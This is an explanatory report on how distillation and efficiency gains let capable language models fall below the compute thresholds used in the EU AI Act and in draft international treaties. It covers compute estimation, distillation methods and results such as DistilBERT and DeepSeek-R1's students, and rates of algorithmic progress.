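# Distilled and compute-efficient AI models below treaty compute thresholds

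## What do the compute list and the capability list each do in an agreement?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute, so governments and researchers worried about the most capable models have written rules that apply above a fixed amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A United States executive order of October 2023 set another at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that use compute thresholds, but no such treaty is in force.

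Some of these schemes use two lists. The compute list sorts training runs by compute thresholds, and the capability list sorts finished models into tiers by their capability test results. A run that crosses a compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that its model belongs in a particular tier, which a capability test then confirms or overturns. The arrangement depends on dangerous models requiring large training runs. A developer who reaches the same capability with a smaller run, by training on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) or by using better algorithms and data, may never have to submit the model for a test.

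### Estimating the compute of a run

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week. A real run would need more chips or more time, because real runs fall well short of a chip's theoretical speed.

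For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust each parameter, the parameters being the numbers that make up the model. The forward pass costs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Hence

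C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and it comes out higher, at 1.3 × 10^23. Size alone is therefore a poor guide. For a sense of the larger thresholds, take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters: 10 trillion tokens would cost 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 17 trillion would take it just past the European line.

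The rule suits dense transformers, the standard language-model design in which every parameter is used to process every token. Developers of other models can estimate compute from their hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. In the Commission's example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but a run that a developer estimates in good faith at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be slightly above a threshold of 10^25.

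How compute is counted also matters. Chips can do the same arithmetic faster at lower numerical precision, but the Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching. There is more disagreement about which activities to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, while the AI Act also counts later stages.

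### Why compute comes first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would ideally limit capability directly. Its draft treaty does not, because, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of a regime based on MIRI's draft, adds that waiting would also give inspectors more to do, because once a catastrophically dangerous system exists, they would have to monitor the chips that run models as well as the chips that train them.

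Compute can be estimated earlier than capability. Developers of large models reserve chips and budgets well ahead, so they can estimate a run's total before it starts. Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can report that without access to the model or its training data. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer could hold down a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting a run's compute while using the same algorithms does produce a weaker model. The condition about algorithms matters because, as Heim and Koessler grant, better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. They class this as gradual progress in the field rather than circumvention.

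A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP also has the advantage of exempting most universities and small firms, because training runs that large are expensive. Assuming an optimistic rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

However, compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and a compute threshold is subject to the error in all three. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude measures should trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and that better but costlier measures should determine when heavier duties apply. They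 call compute an "initial filter", to be followed by capability tests.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the second step. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that a test for dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody thought to test for. In their scheme, compute alone triggers the pause, and capability tests are used to recalibrate the threshold. So Heim and Koessler would let a good test result relieve a developer of some duties, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would not rely on it that much.

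### Four outcomes, and the one without a test

A training run falls above or below the threshold, and the resulting model is dangerous or it isn't. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Run above the threshold** | Caught: the test confirms the presumption | False alarm: the test releases the model |
| **Run below the threshold** | Missed: nobody tests the model | Rightly left alone, also without a test |

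A compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", but they exclude some models that cross it. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also recognize that a model below 10^23 FLOP may be competent at a wide range of tasks. Heim and Koessler likewise accept that some high-compute models may be of little concern and that certain low-compute models could pose significant risks.

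Of these two errors, a capability test given only to models above the compute threshold can reduce false alarms but not missed models. Let A be the set of models above the threshold and T the set of models that the test would find dangerous. If only models in A take the test, the tier contains A ∩ T, the models in both sets. Adding the test can therefore only remove models from the tier. A perfect test removes every false alarm and leaves the number of missed models unchanged. An imperfect test adds misses whenever evaluators fail to draw out what a dangerous model can do.

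Suppose that developers train 100 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and that 15 of the 100 are dangerous: 12 above the threshold and 3 below. Without a test, the tier holds all 20 models above the threshold, including 8 that aren't dangerous. With a perfect test, it holds only the 12 dangerous ones, but the 3 below the threshold are still outside it. Now suppose that efficiency improves until developers can train 10 of the 15 dangerous models below the threshold. The tier shrinks to 5 models, though every test result is still correct. An authority that relied on its own test records would see perfect accuracy and a falling number of dangerous models, and it might well take both as good signs.

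The test indirectly helps with missed models. If a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to be examined, each extra false alarm does little harm, so negotiators can set the threshold low. How low they can set it depends on how many examinations the authority can carry out and how reliable they are.

### Presumption and designation in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the clearest example of the two-step structure in existing law. Its upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

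Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model's capabilities determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk tier. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" according to appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute serves as evidence of capability, and a model is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act.

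Article 52 of the same text sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Providers can plan their compute, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the large pretraining run begins. A notice can therefore arrive before there is a model to test. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Suitable evidence includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and details of the architecture and data. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument.

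The European scheme therefore doesn't require officials to examine a model before confirming its tier. If the provider doesn't rebut the presumption, the model stays in the tier.

On paper, the Act can also reach models below the threshold, including those in the cell of the table that the threshold misses. The Commission may designate a model regardless of how much compute it used, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give new reasons.

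A model below 10^25 FLOP legally belongs in the tier from the moment it has high-impact capabilities. However, the guidelines state that, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators by delegated act, a provider must notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Neither condition covers a small new model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable, so the Commission must learn of it in some other way.

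High-impact capabilities are also defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to change over time. A small model that equals the best model of two years ago could fall short of the current standard and still be as useful to a criminal as that older model was. To track a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, an agreement would need a fixed level on its capability list.

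### MIRI's draft and the other treaty proposals

MIRI's draft gives compute a much stricter role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, meaning any later training of an existing model, even one that predates the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train without telling anyone.

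Training runs in the middle band would go through the most procedures. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the developer would submit code, data and a compute estimate to an international technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. The body could then request copies of the model at intermediate stages and halt training if it found something alarming. An earlier version of the text, *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more explicitly that "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" are grounds for a pause.

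Under this draft, capability evidence can lead to stricter rules for a run, and the technical body may use tests to update the thresholds. But such evidence generally cannot excuse a run above 10^24. A developer has no right to show that such a model would be harmless, apart from special exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. The draft even treats unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

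MIRI deliberately sets its compute threshold low enough to ban training many models that it does not consider dangerous. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, though MIRI does not regard even the frontier models of 2025 as dangerous in the relevant sense. People could keep using models that already exist. Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. MIRI combines the strictest requirement with the lowest threshold because it thinks failing to catch even one superintelligence would be fatal, and it admits that nobody knows how much compute training one would take.

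A low threshold means the agreement misses fewer models, but it still misses some. MIRI describes its figures as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 is too little even with whatever secret research follows. The draft also restricts research, partly to protect the second assumption. The agreement's hardware limits only partly back up these thresholds. Anyone could keep a cluster equivalent to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to be impractical and perhaps noticeable. But by the same arithmetic, it would reach 10^22 in a little over a week.

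Other proposals differ widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early and simple one that bans anything above one agreed threshold. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) add a licensing band below the ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compiles the figures below for the four drafts. The AI Act is included for comparison.

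| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter control from (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
| EU AI Act (in force) | no ban | 10^25, rebuttable presumption |

Koopmanschap and Barten class the 10^25 threshold from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but the paper itself gives the number as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Even so, the bans range from 10^24 to 10^27, a factor of a thousand, and the drafters disagree about where danger begins as well as how much risk to accept. The treaty proposal closest to presumption and confirmation may be the conditional treaty announced in the forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which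 combines mandatory model audits with a compute threshold above which development requires rigorous oversight.

### The chemical precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a model for tiered lists of this kind. It sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with a history or high potential of use as weapons and little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in bulk. As the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains, inspectors may visit any declared Schedule 1 production facility, but a Schedule 2 site only above 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, and a Schedule 3 site only above 200 tonnes. They may also inspect some plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because the equipment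 there could produce toxic ones. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the treaty's administering body, the OPCW, specifies that the schedules exist for verification and do not define chemical weapons, so leaving a substance off the list does not make it lawful as a weapon. The comparison with AI fails in one respect, because the capability achievable with 10^24 FLOP changes over time, while a kilogram of sarin is as lethal now as when negotiators put it in Schedule 1. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their own threshold to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

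## How does distillation put a large model's abilities into a small one?

Distillation is one reason a fixed amount of compute can produce increasingly capable models. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. This can make the student more capable than the same amount of ordinary training would. The idea dates from at least 2006, when Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed a large collection of models into a single small one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and standard form. They mainly wanted models that needed less compute to serve many users, but distillation also reduced the compute needed for training, which is what matters for a compute threshold.

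### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A language model reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution by moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

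In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and training lowers the loss by raising that probability at the expense of every other token's. In distillation, the teacher's whole distribution becomes the target. If p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i the student's, the loss at each position is the cross-entropy:

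L_teacher = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

This loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence.

Hinton and colleagues got better results by keeping the correct answers in the training as well, where they had them. The combined loss is

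L = (1 − λ) × L_true + λ × T² × L_teacher

where L_true is the ordinary loss at temperature 1, L_teacher uses the same raised temperature for both models, and λ sets the balance between them. They generally gave the correct answers a considerably lower weight than the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² is there because the adjustments that L_teacher produces shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without it, every rise in temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence. After training, the student runs at temperature 1 like any other model.

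### An example with four words

In this example, the vocabulary has only four words, and the models predict the last word of the training text "The cat slept on the sofa" from the words before it. The teacher's logits are 5 for "sofa", 4 for "bed", 3 for "floor" and −2 for "theorem". The table shows the resulting probabilities at temperature 1, next to those of a half-trained student. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's, which gives the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to each of the student's logits.

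| Word | Target from the text | Teacher | Student | Change from the text | Change from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 100% | 66.5% | 40% | +0.60 | +0.26 |
| bed | 0% | 24.5% | 10% | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| floor | 0% | 9.0% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| theorem | 0% | 0.06% | 40% | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The two targets move the student's scores for "sofa" and "theorem" in the same direction, but they move its score for "bed" in opposite directions. Ordinary training lowers that score because "bed" is wrong in this sentence, while the teacher's distribution raises it because cats often sleep on beds. Ordinary training would eventually teach the student this too, but only through other sentences in which a cat sleeps on a bed. The teacher has already trained on such sentences, and its probabilities pass on part of what it learned from them, so the student can often learn from much less data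 and therefore with less compute.

At temperature 2, the teacher's probabilities become 49.9%, 30.3%, 18.4% and 1.5%. The probability of "theorem" has risen about 25-fold, so differences among very unlikely words have a noticeable effect on the loss. Those differences can be informative. For example, Hinton and colleagues point out that a good image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

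In a test of distillation on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20. Distillation closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the two networks. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against overfitting, while the large one had several.

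In another run, the researchers removed all images of 3s from the student's training data. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. Its only information about threes came from the small probabilities that the teacher had given to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student can therefore learn an ability that its training examples don't demonstrate.

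### DistilBERT

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) reported an early success with language models in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They distilled BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, into a student with half as many layers and 40% fewer parameters (66 million instead of 110 million). The student scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's score of 79.5.

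Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the compute used to train DistilBERT at 3% of BERT's. That figure may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, the student, on 8 Nvidia V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compared this with RoBERTa's training, which took 1,024 of the same chips for a day, so DistilBERT used 2.9% as many chip-hours. Neither percentage includes the compute used to train the teacher, and how laws should count that compute is disputed.

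Unlike many students, DistilBERT also began training with layers copied from its teacher, taking every second layer of BERT. When its developers started from random parameters instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 points when they removed the teacher's probabilities from the loss. Much of the saving therefore came from reusing the teacher's parameters, which requires a copy of them.

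### Probabilities, text and written reasoning

Many developers now use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. In the example above, a teacher writing the sentence picks "sofa" about two times in three and "bed" about one time in four. Each sentence gives the student only one word at that position, but averaged over many sentences, the adjustments are the same as those from the full distribution. Text is a noisier signal than the probabilities, so the student needs more of it.

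Training the student on text the teacher writes also lets a developer filter that text. If the teacher solves a mathematics problem correctly in only some of its attempts, the developer can keep the correct ones and discard the rest. The student then trains on better work than the teacher produces on average.

A student can learn even more from the teacher's written reasoning. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which teaches the student very little about how to find it. A worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, including checks and abandoned attempts, and the student learns to predict each token.

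When a student trained only on finished solutions works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it must then continue from situations its training never covered. If it errs at a small rate ε per step, the worst-case total error over n steps grows roughly as ε × n², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple that error. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews methods that address this by having the student write its own attempt while the teacher supplies probabilities for each step, including the steps after a mistake. These methods work only as far as the teacher can recover from the student's errors. One study in the survey found that a teacher's accuracy in mathematics declined as the student's part of the solution grew longer.

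These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher.

| What the student trains on | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | A copy of the teacher, or a service that returns its scores, and normally a shared vocabulary |
| The teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | A way to submit text and get back at least the probability of each token in it |
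| Text that the teacher writes | Ordinary use of the teacher, for example through a chat service |
| The teacher's written reasoning | Ordinary use of a teacher whose reasoning is visible |

The last two rows matter most for an agreement because they cover models whose parameters the developer has never released, and restrictions on access would have to reach ordinary customers. However, training on text alone does not always transfer the teacher's abilities. Song and Zheng cite earlier evidence that a student can closely imitate the style of a teacher's answers and still lack much of the teacher's competence.

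### The small students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of distillation through written reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its model R1, which MIRI's ban would have covered, learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes six smaller models distilled from R1.

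DeepSeek collected about 600,000 worked solutions generated by an intermediate version of R1, mostly in mathematics and programming, keeping only those with correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, largely from the data used to train an earlier model. The student models were existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek trained each one on the combined data two or three times, without using reinforcement learning.

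The paper's 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass takes an estimated 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and two or three passes take 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21. MIRI's draft would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, at least forty times as much. The estimate excludes the original training of the Qwen model, which took far more compute, and all the compute used to make the teacher. According to DeepSeek, creating the examples took only 5,000 chip-hours, which cost about $10,000.

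DeepSeek also tested whether the small model could have learned the same skills without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model made 512 attempts per step, so it wrote over five million solutions in total. The table compares the results with R1's own scores. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a test of PhD-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. All figures are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

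| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the self-taught model on every test. It closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the self-taught model and R1 on AIME, but only a little over two-fifths on GPQA. That difference fits the training data, which was three-quarters mathematics and code and included only about 10,000 examples from other science and technical subjects. GPQA also depends more on knowledge, and a small model can store less of it.

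The reinforcement learning run was a reasonable baseline, since it roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model of the same size. However, the comparison doesn't control for compute. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the compute needed for large-scale reinforcement learning on small models as enormous but gives no total for this run. The run also started without any worked examples, whereas R1 trained on a set of them before each of its two stages of reinforcement learning, so a more elaborate training process might have narrowed the gap.

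DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on even smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion, made no meaningful progress on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%. The distilled student of that size, built on a newer version of the same base model, reached 55.5%. A teacher may therefore give a small model abilities that it could not practically have discovered by itself.

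Later work has focused more on combining distillation with reinforcement learning than on revising DeepSeek's comparison of them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of reasoning models, still relies on DeepSeek's own account of that comparison. Many of the methods in Song and Zheng's survey use both, for example by distilling first and using reinforcement learning afterwards, or by applying them at the same time. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its students, so the 2025 scores are better read as a lower bound on what a small student can achieve.

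### When distillation saves compute

R1's students show that distillation can work very well, but they don't show when it is worth the compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied that question systematically by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained the students on the teacher's full probabilities at temperature 1, without the correct answers, and measured pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

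For ordinary training, researchers already had a formula that predicts the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the model or its data grows. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. For a student, Busbridge and colleagues found a formula with a similar outline:

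L_student = L_teacher + G × (A′ / N^α′ + B′ / D^β′)^γ′

L_teacher is the teacher's pretraining loss, and N and D are now the student's parameters and the tokens it trains on. The second term measures how far the student falls short of copying the teacher, and it shrinks as the student or its data grows. G depends on how strong the teacher is relative to what the student could have learned alone, and it rises as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_teacher, so two teachers with the same loss are interchangeable, even if one is much larger. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

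To compare distillation with ordinary training, one has to decide which compute to include. There are three possible items: training the student, running the teacher to produce its probabilities, and training the teacher. Take an imaginary teacher of 30 billion parameters that trained on 600 billion tokens, and a student of 3 billion parameters that trains on 300 billion. At about two operations per parameter for a forward pass and six for a training step, the bill is as follows:

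| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 3 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 6 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

The student's own training is about 4% of the total. Busbridge and colleagues find that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training with the whole budget produces a better student than distillation does, except at very large budgets, where the two are about equal. They argue that this is to be expected, since otherwise training indirectly through another model would beat training directly on the data.

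If the teacher already exists, or the developer wants it for other purposes anyway, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same additional compute. If the developer has also stored the teacher's probabilities from an earlier project, it doesn't need to run the teacher again. Large companies often have a suitable teacher already or want one anyway. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Meta used its largest Llama 4 model as a teacher for the smaller ones. Anyone who downloads a strong open model also has a teacher. Distillation therefore does little for the first developer to reach a capability, but it can sharply reduce the compute that later developers need.

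Distillation's advantage also disappears with enough data and compute. Ordinary training always catches up, because distillation helps a student learn faster but doesn't change what a model of its size can represent. Ordinary training needs more data and compute to catch up when the student is larger, so larger students benefit from a teacher over a wider range of budgets.

The experiments behind these results used the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary English web text, which is poorly suited to testing reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold when a teacher writes the training text, as with R1's students, but they did not test this. Their formula can't be used to estimate how much compute a developer saves by training on a reasoning model's solutions.

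### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the formula, L_teacher falls as the teacher improves, but G rises because the student copies a stronger teacher less closely. To illustrate with invented numbers, a weak teacher might have a loss of 2.6 and a student that falls short of it by 0.1, so the student's loss is 2.7. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.3 and a shortfall of 0.2, gives a student loss of 2.5. The strongest teacher, with a loss of 2.1, might leave a shortfall of 0.5, which raises the student's loss back to 2.6.

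The paper also proves that the effect occurs in a simplified mathematical model. Suppose that a task consists of many separate patterns, that a student can represent only the first 10, and that the teacher has a limited total strength to spread over the patterns it has learned. As the teacher grows from 5 patterns to 10, the student can copy everything it adds. Beyond 10, part of the teacher's strength goes to patterns the student can't represent. This leaves less for the first 10, so the student copies a weaker version of them. Real networks are far more complicated, but small ones behaved similarly on an artificial puzzle. There the student also got worse when the teacher stayed the same size and trained on more data, so the gap depends on how much the teacher has learned, not only on its size.

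R1's students show the limits of size in practice. The table lists the four that DeepSeek built on Qwen models. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison, a general model from 2024 that does not reason at length.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
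| 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only about half as many of the programming problems. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A very small student can thus be strong in one narrow skill and weak elsewhere, which makes it harder to infer its capability from a general score. Larger students also do not always score higher. One built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

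Newer methods have not clearly removed the limit. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 experiment in which some students outscored their teachers, but only when the student was the same size as its teacher or learned from several teachers. The student that was smaller than its teacher scored lower than it did.

A developer can limit the effect of the capacity gap by choosing a teacher to suit the student. Busbridge and colleagues cite two other remedies from earlier research. The developer can stop the teacher's training early, or distil in stages, with a medium-sized model learning from the large one and then teaching the small one. Each extra stage takes compute, but the intermediate model can be reused to teach any number of later students.

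## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Distillation, better algorithms and better data all make it possible to reach a given capability with a smaller training run. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed to a particular model, so researchers usually measure their combined effect. According to most recent estimates, the required compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year, with very wide margins of error.

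### Effective compute

A simple formula, which Epoch AI sets out in a 2026 newsletter essay, links efficiency to the size of a run:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the compute that methods from some earlier date needed to reach a given capability, divided by the compute that current methods need. If current methods need a tenth of the compute, the gain is 10. A run of 10^24 FLOP then performs as well as a run of 10^25 FLOP would have with the old methods, so its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold counts only training compute, so better methods can raise a model's effective compute without moving the model across the threshold.

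Seen from the other direction, the compute required for a fixed capability shrinks. If a capability first took F₀ FLOP and required compute falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it takes

F(t) = F₀ / r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a hundredfold fall, such as from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, takes 4.2 years. It takes two years if the annual factor is 10, and a little over a year if it is 60.

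### Catch-up and frontier progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a capability falls each year after a model first reaches it. Researchers can measure it from each model's release date, test scores and training compute alone. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the capability of the largest training runs. It is harder to measure because it requires comparing those runs with a model that nobody trained, one that used the old methods and a modern compute budget. Researchers usually estimate that model's capability by training small models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

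Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because a follower knows the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader got there, and can often train on the leader's outputs. This last method, distillation, therefore speeds up catch-up much more than frontier progress.

If an agreement sets fixed capability tiers, the catch-up rate determines how soon small training runs reach a listed tier, while frontier progress mainly affects how soon anyone reaches the next tier. Several of the best-known estimates measure something closer to frontier progress, which is one reason they disagree with the others.

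### The older figure of 3× a year

For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, halving about every seven and a half months. The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×. The researcher Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code, but correcting it changed the numbers little.

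The estimate is a poor guide to current models because its data end before reasoning models appeared and it leaves out all gains from post-training. Its age alone is not a reason to dismiss it, though, since a later statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which captures some post-training gains, also came to 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

### Putting models on one capability scale

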